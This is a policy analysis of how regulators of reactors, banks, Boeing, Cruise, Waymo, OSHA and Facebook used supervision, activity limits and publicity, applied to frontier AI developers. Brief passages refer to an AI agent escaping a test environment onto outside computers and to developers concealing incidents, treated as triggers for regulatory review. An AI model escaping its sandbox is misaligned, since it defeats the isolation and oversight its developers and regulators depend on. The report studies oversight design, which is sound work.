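Each operating plant will still have two resident inspectors, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). They observe daily work, learn how that plant runs and can respond quickly when something fails.

The agency's figures support this choice. Over ten years, inspectors made 972 findings under the procedure that checks whether operators fix their problems. Twelve were White, and the team that visited every two years made none of them. Staff concluded that inspectors were more likely to catch significant problems during daily work and follow-up checks. Team visits may still lead operators to fix problems beforehand, which the count doesn't measure. But the figures are a reason not to rely on one large annual audit of an AI developer.

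### How supervisors rate banks

US bank examiners rate a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, the quality of its loans and other assets, management, earnings, access to cash, and exposure to changes in markets. They then give it an overall rating on the same scale. Banks are not allowed to publish their ratings. Secrecy makes it easier for a bank to speak openly with its examiners and prevents a bad rating from starting a run by depositors, but it also keeps the public from telling whether supervisors are doing their job.

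When bank examiners find a weakness, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", a written notice that the bank's management and board must fix it. The notice carries no fine. If the bank doesn't fix the problem, supervisors can lower its rating or issue a formal order.

A poor rating restricts what a bank can do. A bank rated 3 or worse generally loses access to fast approval for new branches and mergers, and it pays more for deposit insurance. A financial group may also need the Federal Reserve's permission to enter new lines of business if the Fed no longer considers one of its banks well managed. In 2018, the Fed imposed an unusually severe restriction on Wells Fargo by capping its total assets.

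The cost of a bad rating therefore depends on the bank's plans. If a merger would earn a bank $30 million a year and a downgrade delays it by two years, the bank loses $60 million without being fined. A bank with no plans to expand loses much less. This kind of penalty would suit frontier developers, nearly all of which want to expand, if the state AI laws required approvals.

Findings can also pile up without effect. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's review. Supervisors had rated the bank satisfactory until mid-2022, while it was growing very fast. They had seen many of its weaknesses but were slow to impose consequences for them.

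### What happens when supervision weakens or intensifies

Examiners spend more time on troubled banks, so a simple comparison would make supervision look harmful. Two studies found ways around this.

*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) studies a change in the supervision of savings and loan associations. In 1983 the federal agency that supervised them moved a regional office from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. Most of the supervisory staff didn't go, and yearly examinations in the district fell from 261 to 173 within two years. The written rules for the associations stayed the same.

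Kandrac and Schlusche compared associations in that district with those elsewhere. The associations that lost their examiners grew faster, moved into riskier assets and relied more on low-quality capital. Their later failures were also more expensive. The district included Texas, where oil and property prices rose and then collapsed in the 1980s, so the result depends on how well the comparison accounts for the local economy. The timing of the office move strengthens the comparison because it was unrelated to how much risk any particular association was taking.

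Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) studied the opposite case in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*. They used records of how Federal Reserve supervisors spent their time and found that the largest banks in each of the Fed's 12 districts received extra attention, even after accounting for size and complexity. A bank of a given size might rank in the top five in one district and much lower in another, so the economists matched top-five banks with similar banks that ranked lower in their own districts.

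The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and steadier earnings, and they suffered less in downturns. They didn't grow more slowly or earn lower profits. Matching can't remove every difference between two banks, but this result agrees with the evidence from Little Rock. It also suggests that close supervision can reduce risk without holding a company back much, which addresses the main fear about applying it to AI.

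Neither study's findings depend on fines, which is encouraging for a regulator whose fines are capped. However, bank supervisors could restrict or close a failing bank, and bankers knew it, so the studies measure the effect of supervisors' attention when it is backed by those powers. An official who could only visit and write letters might have less influence.

### The dispute over what examiners may criticize

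American bank regulators have recently tried to narrow the reasons for a finding. In October 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed a rule that would limit matters requiring attention mainly to practices that could materially harm a bank's finances, and to violations of law. In November the Federal Reserve published a document instructing its examiners to concentrate on material financial risk and give less weight to procedures and documents. The Fed also relaxed its test for large financial groups, so that from early 2026 a group could count as well managed with one deficient grade out of three. Previously, one deficient grade was enough to fail.

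Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, and other supporters argue that examiners had spent too much effort on paperwork and too little on the risks that cause banks to fail. Silicon Valley Bank is their best example. It had dozens of findings, but it failed because it had made a large bet on interest rates and its depositors could withdraw their money overnight. A shorter list of findings might have made the serious problems harder to ignore. Banks also spend substantial money answering minor findings.

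Michael Barr, who held Bowman's post before her, has opposed the changes. Critics mainly argue that bad management usually shows up before losses do. If examiners have to wait until they can demonstrate a threat to a bank's finances, they may act only after the problems have become expensive to fix. Silicon Valley Bank's failure also supports the critics, because its profits looked healthy while its risk controls were weak.

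Both sides have a point about banks, but the critics' argument is stronger for frontier AI. A bank examiner who ignores procedures can still look at capital, losses and cash. AI has no equally good measure of danger, and much of the evidence is therefore about procedure, such as whether the developer ran its tests and kept its logs. An AI agency that could act only on demonstrated harm would often have to wait for an incident. An agency without that restriction can still follow the supporters' advice by ranking its findings and closing the trivial ones quickly.

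### What an AI regulator has and lacks

Graduated oversight in these industries depends on conditions that took decades to build.

| Condition | Reactors and banks | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who know the firm | Two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant; 15 to 20 Federal Reserve staff for each of the eight largest banking groups in 2014 | The state laws don't provide for any |
| Long records | Quarterly results for reactors since 2000, and bank ratings for longer | Less than a year of reports in California |
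| Comparable units | More than 50 nuclear plants and thousands of banks | A handful of developers |
| Published triggers | The action matrix, and to a lesser extent the rules tied to bank ratings | None yet |

An agency can't bring about the second condition sooner or create more frontier developers. It can partly compensate by comparing each developer's new model with the previous one, and by running the same test on every company's models in the same month. These comparisons would be weaker than the NRC's because the models and the tests keep changing.

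Published triggers would be the quickest to create. A state could announce that a late report triggers a phone call, a skipped test triggers a 40-hour review, and an agent's escape onto outside computers triggers a 200-hour review. Developers would know the consequence of each violation in advance, and officials would find it harder to quietly overlook one. The first thresholds would be partly guesswork, since AI has no accepted counterpart to the NRC's estimates of how much a fault raises the chance of a reactor accident. A legislature would also have to give the agency the power to inspect developers and charge them for its hours.

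### The case for continuous supervision of AI companies

*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (Peter Wills, 2025) proposes supervising these companies much as the Fed supervises the largest banks. A dedicated team would have broad rights to see documents, question staff and attend meetings. It could also prohibit, delay, change or reverse the deployment of a model.

Supporters of this approach argue that a company can learn to satisfy a fixed reporting requirement without becoming safer, but can't prepare as easily for a supervisor who may ask for any record. Continuous supervision also covers the months between releases, when a developer may be using its most capable model internally. A supervisor might also have missed the January break-in that Anthropic found only in August, but could have asked which transcripts the company's search had left out.

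The team would supervise the company at several levels of detail, as bank supervisors do. It would receive frequent routine data and meet regularly with staff. It would begin by judging whether the company manages risk well, and would occasionally investigate one subject in depth, for example by repeating a safety test that had a surprising result. Useful evidence would include logs of what models did, records of their reasoning, and versions of the models without safeguards.

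Supervisors might not need a permanent office at each AI developer. Nuclear inspectors should see a reactor's valves and pumps in person, but most evidence about an AI model is digital, and British bank supervisors generally work without a permanent office at each bank. Supervisors should still go to the developer's premises to work directly on a model's weights, because a second copy of the weights would give thieves another target.

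A shortage of qualified people is more likely to be the obstacle than money. The NRC bills $337 an hour and expects each employee who does direct work to spend about 1,481 hours a year on it, so one person costs the industry roughly $500,000 a year. A team of 20 would cost $10 million a year, which Anthropic earned in about 78 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Even if AI specialists cost three times as much, a levy on the developers could easily pay for them. Finding 100 qualified people, 20 for each of five developers, would be much harder, especially when those developers are trying to hire the same people.

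That competition also makes regulatory capture more likely. Supervisors who spend years with one company may adopt its views or hope for a job there. Wills suggests reassigning them to a different company at least every five years, making them wait several years before joining a company they supervised, and examining the same issue at several companies at once. These remedies work less well in a small industry. With five developers, a supervisor soon runs out of new companies to supervise, and a long ban on working for any of them would deter many good candidates.

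Supervisors would also depend on the company to select and explain much of what they read, since 20 people can't review hundreds of millions of transcripts. They would still catch more violations than an agency that only receives reports. But better detection adds little deterrence when the cap on fines is low, so the power to delay or limit a deployment is essential to the proposal.

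## Activity limits and publicity in aviation, driving and workplace safety

American regulators have limited the operations of an aircraft maker, a large bank and two operators of driverless cars. An activity limit restricts what a firm may produce, release or operate until it meets stated conditions. It can cost the firm far more than the maximum fine, and it reduces the public's exposure to a danger while the firm works on it. Workplace safety regulators have also used publicity, a much cheaper sanction, by reporting violations to local newspapers.

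### Boeing's production cap

On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off a new Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 Max 9 shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. None of the 177 people on board was seriously injured, according to WRVO's *FAA seeks to fine Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations* (2025). Shepardson and Catchpole reported for Reuters that the plane was missing four key bolts.

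The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded similar jets for inspection and capped production of the 737 Max at 38 a month. Its head, Mike Whitaker, said the agency would not agree to any increase until it was satisfied that Boeing had addressed quality-control concerns, according to Fortune (2024). In October 2025 the FAA raised the limit to 42, after its inspectors conducted what Yamat and Funk (2025) described as extensive reviews of the production lines. The trade site AirInsight reported in *737 MAX* (2026) that the agency had lifted the cap by March 2026 and that Boeing was moving toward 47 jets a month.

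Twenty months after the accident, the FAA (2025) proposed fining Boeing $3,139,319, the legal maximum, for violations from September 2023 to February 2024. Its inspectors had found hundreds of breaches of quality rules at Boeing's factory and at a supplier's. They also found that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague to approve a jet so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The colleague, whose job was to certify planes on the FAA's behalf, had judged the jet substandard.

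Airlines pay most of a jet's price on delivery, so a production cap quickly reduces a manufacturer's income. Suppose each jet Boeing can't deliver costs it $5 million in profit. A cap that holds output four jets a month below what the factory could build would then cost Boeing $20 million a month, which is more than six times the fine, or about 76 times the fine over a year.

A cap costs this much only if the company would otherwise produce more. In 2024, Boeing's output fell well below the cap of 38 a month because of the investigations and a strike that idled its factories for almost eight weeks, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025). The cap probably cost Boeing little in its first year, though it stopped the company from rushing to catch up afterward.

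It is hard to say how much safer the cap made Boeing's planes. The inspectors' approval is evidence that the factories improved, but it isn't a count of defects. Boeing also replaced its chief executive and faced closer inspection during the same period, so even a clear fall in defects wouldn't show what the cap contributed.

The Federal Reserve's cap on Wells Fargo lasted much longer, from February 2018 to June 2025. After employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Fed barred the bank from growing beyond its assets at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion, until it improved its governance and risk controls. If the bank would otherwise have grown by 5% in the first year and earned 1% on the extra assets, losing that first year's growth alone cost it about $1 billion a year. Existing customers lost little, because the bank could keep all the business it had. The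 Fed judged that the bank had met the conditions, but seven years is a long time to fix management problems, and there is no way to know how soon the bank would have fixed them without the cap.

### Cruise's missing paragraph

On October 2, 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian and stopped, then started again and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet.

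Federal rules required Cruise to report the crash within a day. According to the company's later consent order with NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, Cruise gave officials a video of the whole event on October 3, but its written report that day left out the dragging. A second report on the crash also left it out, and Cruise later had to add detail to its reports on four other crashes.

NHTSA announced a $1.5 million penalty against Cruise in September 2024. According to the agency, the order also required the company to report for two years on its fleet, mileage, software updates and traffic violations, and to meet officials every quarter.

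California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had indefinitely suspended Cruise's permits to test and deploy driverless cars 22 days after the crash (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). The DMV's grounds included findings that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information, according to CBS News. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. It soon stopped driverless operations across the country, as Chapman (2024), in *NHTSA*, reported for the Associated Press. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing its cost and growing competition.

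Cruise had been without its driverless permits for 11 months when it received the federal penalty. The suspension shows how much a company can lose when an agency that depends on its reports stops believing them. It provides no evidence on whether Cruise's software would have become safer, because it removed the danger by taking the cars off the road.

### Waymo's freeway ban

In April 2026, the California DMV adopted rules that let it impose more precise limits on a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in bad weather, according to the agency's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

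That spring, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones. The recall notice listed six such incidents in Phoenix and seven around San Francisco, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo paused freeway service in May, recalled its cars in June and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

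The fix failed, and Waymo's cars were involved in 11 more incidents with closed lanes between October 1 and November 9 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Three cars entered a construction closure south of San Francisco, and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets and recalled all 4,488 of its cars, but by November 30 it had no permanent remedy for the closed-lane problem.

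To get the ban lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Evidence matters because Waymo had already announced one fix that didn't last. Federal investigators are also investigating its cars for passing stopped school buses. Most of those violations came after Waymo said it had deployed a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

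It is too early to tell whether the ban has improved Waymo's software. While driverless Waymos are off California's freeways, they can't enter construction zones there, so a lack of incidents in those zones isn't evidence that the software has improved.

The ban may also make some trips less safe, because some passengers will now travel by freeway with a human driver, who may be more likely to crash. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that their crash rate per million miles was falling. But a low average crash rate is weak evidence about the danger to a road crew when a car drives into a closed lane at speed, and that danger exists even if none of the freeway incidents caused an injury. The DMV limited the loss of safety by letting Waymo continue its service on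 city streets.

### Why the conditions matter

A company that has paid a fine gains nothing further from fixing the fault, unless it fears another fine. An agency can instead limit the company's activities until it fixes the fault, which costs the company money for as long as the fault remains.

Suppose an order limiting a company's activity costs it $5 million a month and a repair costs $30 million. If the order expires after four months, waiting costs $20 million, so the company waits. If the order has no end date, the repair pays for itself after six months.

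The company also has to believe that the agency will accept a good repair. If the limit would otherwise cost it $100 million and it sees only a one-in-four chance that officials would accept the repair and lift the order, the repair is worth $25 million to it, so it won't spend $30 million on one. Vague conditions can therefore weaken an expensive limit, though Waymo knows which situations its cars have to handle.

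Officials may hesitate to impose a limit that hurts many people outside the company. The cap on Boeing's production made airlines wait longer for planes, and a complete halt would have hurt them and Boeing's suppliers much more. A narrow limit is easier to defend, so companies are more likely to believe a threat to impose one.

### One press release and 210 inspections

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces federal workplace safety rules, has far too few inspectors to visit most workplaces. In May 2009 it told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. About 1% of inspections led to penalties that large.

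*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this threshold to measure how publicity affected other employers. It compared later inspections of workplaces near firms whose penalties fell on either side of it. A firm penalized $41,000 is probably much like one penalized $39,000, and firms didn't know about the threshold, so they couldn't try to stay below it.

OSHA didn't always follow its own rule. In Johnson (2017), an earlier draft, crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Later inspections of workplaces in the same sector and within 5 kilometers found an average of 0.45 fewer violations than the 2.36 found near firms below the threshold. If the releases caused the whole difference, each one prevented about 1.7 violations per inspection (0.45/0.26), a reduction of about 73%.

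Serious accidents fell too. Over three years, groups of workplaces near a firm just above the threshold averaged 0.13, or 47%, fewer inspections prompted by a death or by the hospitalization of several workers. Workplaces in other sectors didn't improve.

The estimate of 210 inspections comes from a wider area. In Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020), Johnson said that OSHA conducts about 311 inspections in the same industry within 31 miles during the three years after a release, and that violations at those workplaces fall by about 30%. Earlier research found that an inspection cuts later violations at the inspected workplace by up to 48%. Multiplying 311 by 30/48 gives 194, and the published figure of 210 presumably uses less rounded numbers. The 2017 draft's estimate of "at least 40" was based on only the 20 or so inspections within 5 kilometers.

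So the result depends heavily on how many similar firms are nearby. OSHA would also still need its inspectors, because each press release requires an inspection that finds serious violations.

Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA before the policy began, told Safety+Health that too many things affect workplace safety to credit a press release, and he doubted that the effect would last. Johnson's comparison largely addresses the first objection, since those other influences should be similar on both sides of the threshold, and the improvement lasted for the three years he studied. Foulke's objection to the trigger was stronger, because a firm with 100 minor violations and a $5,000 penalty escaped publicity even if it was more careless than a firm above the threshold.

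OSHA ended the policy in 2017, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020).

### Who has to be listening

Bad publicity hurts a firm only if somebody acts on it. Johnson (2022) found that publicity led to large safety improvements where labor unions were strong and none where they were weak, probably because organized workers could use the news to demand safer conditions. The effect was also larger in places with robust local newspapers.

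Customers can also respond to publicity. Starbucks stopped buying from a flavorings maker a week after OSHA publicized violations there, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. A former head of OSHA said company lawyers had told him that their clients worried more about a press release than about a fine.

Bad publicity could hurt frontier developers because their engineers are scarce and can easily find other jobs, and their large business customers can switch to a rival. But these developers are already in the news every day, so one more critical story may change few minds. To influence engineers and customers, an official finding would have to tell them something they couldn't learn elsewhere, such as that a company had skipped a test it promised to run.

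The total effect on other firms would also be smaller. If a finding against one developer improved each of four rivals as much as an OSHA press release improved the nearest workplaces, it would have the same effect as about six inspections (4 × 73/48). That would still be valuable, since a thorough inspection of a frontier developer takes weeks of work by scarce experts.

Publicity might work even without a fine. California's new driving rules let police send a company a notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of such cars, said that a ticket for several hundred dollars means little to a big company, and that one could argue that just recording violations is enough.

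### When publicity punishes candor

OSHA's inspectors usually found violations themselves, so a firm couldn't avoid a press release about them by keeping quiet. An AI agency, however, would learn of many incidents only from the developer.

The developer in the earlier example reports an incident because follow-up costs it $1.4 million, while concealment has a 30% chance of costing it $5 million. Suppose bad publicity costs it another $1 million.

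| What the agency publicizes | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.4 million | $1.5 million | Report |
| Every incident it learns about | $2.4 million | $1.8 million | Silence |
| Only concealed incidents | $1.4 million | $1.8 million | Report |

The agency should therefore name companies that hide incidents or break their promises, and be slow to name those that come forward. The public still needs to learn about new dangers. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to publish a yearly anonymized summary of incident reports from 2027. Because there are so few developers, readers may guess which company had an incident, so the summary should focus on what failed and how to prevent it from happening again.

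The same reasoning applies to activity limits, which can harm a developer much more than bad publicity. If every report led to a halt, developers would report very little. A developer that promptly reports and contains a fault should face a narrower limit than one that hides the same fault, and no limit if the danger has passed. Cruise's suspension left the incentive to be candid unclear, because the DMV cited both the company's misrepresentation and the danger of its cars. Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had been fully candid.

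An agency can lift a mistaken limit, but it can't easily repair a company's reputation after publishing a mistaken finding. Before it publishes, it should show the company its evidence and allow a short time for a reply, unless people need an immediate warning.

### Equivalents for frontier AI

| Measure | Closest precedent | Possible legal route today |
|---|---|---|
| Hold on releasing a model | Cruise's suspended permits | In the EU, an order from the Commission; in the US, a court order |
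| Cap on users or on the number of agents running | Boeing's and Wells Fargo's caps | The same |
| Ban on one kind of internal use | Waymo's freeway ban | In the US, a court order; in the EU, doubtful for a model that isn't on the market |
| Public finding of non-compliance | OSHA's press releases | Announcements of lawsuits, settlements and fines |

The European Union has the clearest power to limit what developers do. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to the usual 3% of turnover. The American state laws rely mainly on fines. New York's bars a large developer from operating without a current disclosure statement, but a developer that ignores the ban pays only $1,000 a day. The remaining option is to go to court, as California has done in asking for an order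 that would change how OpenAI works. A judge may take months or years to decide, whereas California's DMV stopped Cruise in three weeks.

A cap on growth would be very expensive for a frontier developer. If Anthropic's revenue would otherwise grow by 20% from the $17 billion it earned in the third quarter of 2026, freezing its sales for one quarter would cost it $3.4 billion in revenue, or 3,400 times California's maximum fine.

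But such a cap suits only some dangers. Each additional badly built jet adds roughly the same risk, so halving production roughly halves the added risk. With AI, a single user could misuse a model to make a weapon, and a single agent could break out of a test environment. Halving the number of users might leave much of that risk in place, especially if the most determined ones stay. For these hazards, it makes more sense to hold back the release or the dangerous capability.

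A ban on one internal use could be quite narrow. After an escape like the one in July 2026, an agency with the necessary power could stop the developer from testing its agents' hacking skills until the developer showed that the test environment was isolated from the internet. Customers would notice nothing, and other research could continue. The developer would have a strong reason to fix the isolation quickly, because it needs those tests to learn how dangerous its next model is. For the same reason, the agency should keep the ban short and not allow the developer to release a model without the tests.

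Such a ban would be harder to enforce than the ones on Boeing and Waymo. Anyone can see a robotaxi on a freeway, and the FAA can count the jets that leave a factory. An AI regulator would need logs of what the agents did, records of computing use, and some way to check that both were complete. Employees could also report a breach, though only those with legal protection are likely to take the risk.

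Public findings would require the least change to existing practice, since attorneys general already announce their cases. However, a company can dismiss a lawsuit's allegations as politics, as OpenAI has done by saying that California singled it out. A finding by technical staff who had examined the records would be harder to dismiss. OSHA's practice of basing publicity on the size of the fine wouldn't transfer well, because a fine capped at $1 million is a poor measure of how serious a violation was. An AI agency could instead publish a finding whenever a developer skipped a promised safety test, gave officials false information or concealed an incident, regardless of the fine.

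## Procedures that add cost but little safety

A regulator that can't fine a company much may order more procedures instead. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, imposed such procedures on Facebook. The company formally complied for years while an outside firm misused its users' data.

### Facebook's privacy assessments

The FTC accused Facebook of misleading users about who could see their personal information. When a member of the public urged a fine, the FTC (2012) replied that it had no authority to seek civil penalties for those violations, so its fines were in effect capped at zero. Facebook instead agreed to an order, which allowed the FTC to seek penalties if the company broke it.

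An FTC order required Facebook to run a privacy program and have an independent professional assess it every two years for 20 years (*Federal Trade Commission Decisions, Volume 154*, 2012). The FTC had to approve the assessor, who had to certify that Facebook's privacy controls were working. An FTC official predicted that such an audit might take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars (Gray, *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, 2018).

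The political data firm Cambridge Analytica illicitly collected data on Facebook users between 2014 and 2016, according to *FOIA Cases*, a page by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group. Estimates of the number affected eventually reached 87 million. The accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's program for February 2015 to February 2017 and concluded that its controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness" (EPIC, 2018). Facebook knew about the misuse at the time, but it isn't clear whether the company told PwC, according to the Associated Press' *Audit Clears Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks* (2018).

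Gray worked from heavily redacted assessments of Facebook and of Google, which was under a similar order. Both companies had chosen a type of audit in which management states that it has a reasonable privacy program and picks the criteria for judging it, and the assessor looks for evidence that the statement is true. Google's assessor checked seven points, such as whether the company had a written program and employees working on it.

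A security expert whom Gray quotes compares two ways to check a company's passwords. An assessor might confirm that the company has a strict password policy, while a more demanding auditor would try to open an account with a weak password. Gray also found no sign that the assessors had mapped where users' data went, so they could hardly have noticed if data went somewhere it shouldn't. Most of the FTC's privacy cases came from problems that a company had overlooked or hadn't properly disclosed, and management's statements will rarely reveal such problems.

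Facebook could also change the standard between assessments, and did, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*. Hoofnagle, in *Assessing the FTC's Privacy Assessments*, argued that policymakers mistook these assessments for formal audits. If so, the procedure may have been worse than useless, because officials who trusted it had less reason to investigate. Facebook had to send the FTC its first assessment automatically, but later ones only on request. From 2012 to 2018, the FTC did not charge Facebook with any violation of the order, despite numerous complaints, according to EPIC's *Facebook’s 2011 FTC Consent Order*.

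After the scandal, the FTC (2019) obtained a new order that corrected several of these faults.

| | 2012 order | 2019 order |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for findings | Not specified beyond professional standards | Assessor may not rely mainly on management's statements |
| Main content | Certification that controls are effective | Gaps and weaknesses, with the evidence examined |
| Who receives it | FTC gets the first, and later ones on request | FTC gets every one within 10 days |
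| What Facebook must tell the assessor | Not specified | All material facts |

A new assessor, Protiviti, then reported gaps and weaknesses in Facebook's program, according to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*. Facebook and the FTC redacted the details, so outsiders can't tell how serious they were. The new rules may not be the only reason the assessment was more critical. PwC had already become more critical in its 2019 report, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal was public by then.

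The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 share one weakness with the 2012 order: the developer writes the framework that the auditor judges it against. But the auditor will have the right to see the necessary material, which should make it harder for a developer to keep quiet about an incident.

### Safety clutter

Even a procedure that a company takes seriously may make it less safe if the work occupies people who would otherwise be looking for hazards. *Safety clutter* (Rae, Provan and colleagues, 2018) defines its title term as work done in the name of safety that doesn't make operations safer. The paper traces clutter to duplicated tasks, rules written for one hazard but applied where they don't belong, and instructions more detailed than the job needs. Clutter also tends to accumulate, because adding a form after an accident is easy, while a manager who removes one may be blamed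 for the next accident.

Frontier developers are likely to face duplicate reporting first. They could have to report a single incident to California, New York and the European Union, each with different deadlines and definitions. If a developer has 40 safety researchers and each spends five hours of a 40-hour week on duplicate forms, it loses the work of five full-time researchers. It can easily afford to pay five more, but it may struggle to find people with the same skills. Lawyers could fill in some of the forms, but someone who understands the model still has to explain why it failed.

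Rae and Provan's work is mainly conceptual and doesn't show how many accidents clutter causes. Figures on the total cost of compliance don't show how much of it is clutter. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier 2026) cites an estimate that the average American firm spends 1.34% of its labor costs on regulatory tasks, which seems modest. It also cites HSBC's estimate that the bank spent $750 million to $800 million a year complying with rules on financial crime, equal to a quarter of its US operating budget. Some of that spending presumably helped catch criminals, so it wasn't all clutter.

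### Burdens on smaller companies

Many procedures cost about the same whatever the size of the company. A $2 million procedure would take 10% of a year's revenue from a start-up that brings in $20 million, but only about 0.003% from a developer that brings in as much as Anthropic. A large developer might welcome a rule requiring such a procedure if it kept rivals out.

Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, may have had such an effect. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a working paper that found the law led about a third of the apps in Google's store to leave, and that the benefit consumers got from apps fell by about a third. The estimate of consumer benefit leaves out any privacy people gained, and some of the apps that left may have been the ones the law was meant to stop.

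In the study that produced the 1.34% estimate, compliance took the largest share of labor costs at workplaces with around 500 employees, rather than at the smallest ones. Exemptions for small firms probably explain part of this.

The revenue threshold in the state AI laws spares small companies most duties. But the duty to report incidents depends only on computing power, so it will cover smaller firms as computing gets cheaper. Training a model just large enough to trigger that duty cost roughly $100 million in 2023, according to O'Keefe and Frazier. If the price of computing halved every two years, the same training would cost about $25 million by 2027. A legislature can avoid this by adding a minimum dollar cost to the definition, as California's vetoed SB 1047 did.

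### Delay to useful products

The wait for a decision can cost more than the paperwork. Before US agencies approve a major project, they have to study its effects on the environment. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a 2014 report by federal auditors that put the average study at 1,675 days, or about four and a half years, and its cost at $250,000 to $2 million. If a project would have earned $10 million a year, a delay that long costs $46 million, at least 23 times as much as the study. (Some projects would have had to wait for other reasons anyway.)

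People have argued about this trade-off longest over medicines. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide because the evidence of its safety was inadequate. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects, and her refusal protected thousands of American children. But when the FDA takes too long over a good drug, patients die who could have lived, and their families rarely learn that the delay was responsible. An official therefore has more to fear from approving a bad drug than from delaying a good one.

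A 1992 law let the FDA charge drug companies fees, hire more reviewers and commit to review deadlines. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the resulting faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of at least 140,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons led to the loss of at most 56,000. However, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

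Both findings can be right, because extra reviewers shorten the wait without weakening the review, while a deadline can push an official to approve a product before answering every question. If a state ever gained the power to hold back the release of AI models, it would do better to charge developers fees to hire more reviewers than to promise a decision by a fixed date whatever the evidence. The drug estimates wouldn't apply to AI, though. Unlike a bad drug, a dangerous model could harm people who never used it. The FDA can also withdraw a drug, but nobody can recall a model whose weights are already public.

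### When a weak rule makes a product less safe

A badly placed safety rule can also reduce safety directly. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, studied a game between a company that makes a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as a medical service. The game has four steps:

1. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the model maker, the specialist or both.
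2. The two companies agree on how to split the revenue.
3. The model maker builds a model with safety level x, or stays out.
4. The specialist raises the safety of the finished product to z, or stays out.

In the simplest version, customers pay for safety, so the product earns revenue equal to z. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the model maker gets a share s of the revenue, the payoffs are:

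model maker: sz − x²

specialist: (1 − s)z − (z − x)²

Without a rule, the model maker chooses a safety level of x = s/2, and the specialist adds (1 − s)/2 regardless of the level it receives. With an even split, each company adds 0.25, so the product's safety level is 0.5.

Now suppose the regulator requires nothing of the model maker but requires the finished product to reach 0.49, a level it already exceeded. The model maker knows that the specialist has to reach 0.49 even if it starts from nothing. With an even split, the specialist would spend 0.2401 on safety to earn 0.245, which leaves just enough profit to stay in business. So the model maker adds no safety, the specialist does the minimum, and the product becomes slightly less safe than it was without the rule.

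| Rule | Safety added by model maker | Safety of product | Model maker's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, even split | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49, even split | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49, new split | 0.245 | 0.49 | 0.370 | 0 |
| Model maker must reach 0.5 and specialist 1, even split | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

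The third row is the paper's numerical example, in which the two companies choose the revenue split that gives them the highest total payoff. The model maker gets 88% of the revenue. Its payoff almost doubles, from 0.1875 to 0.36995, while the specialist makes nothing.

The loss of safety in this example is tiny, but it can be larger. With an even revenue split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe, and a minimum of 0.38 would cut its safety by 24%. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, and one above 0.5 makes the product safer. Laufer and colleagues proved that in this simple version, some weak rule on the specialist will make the product less safe however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

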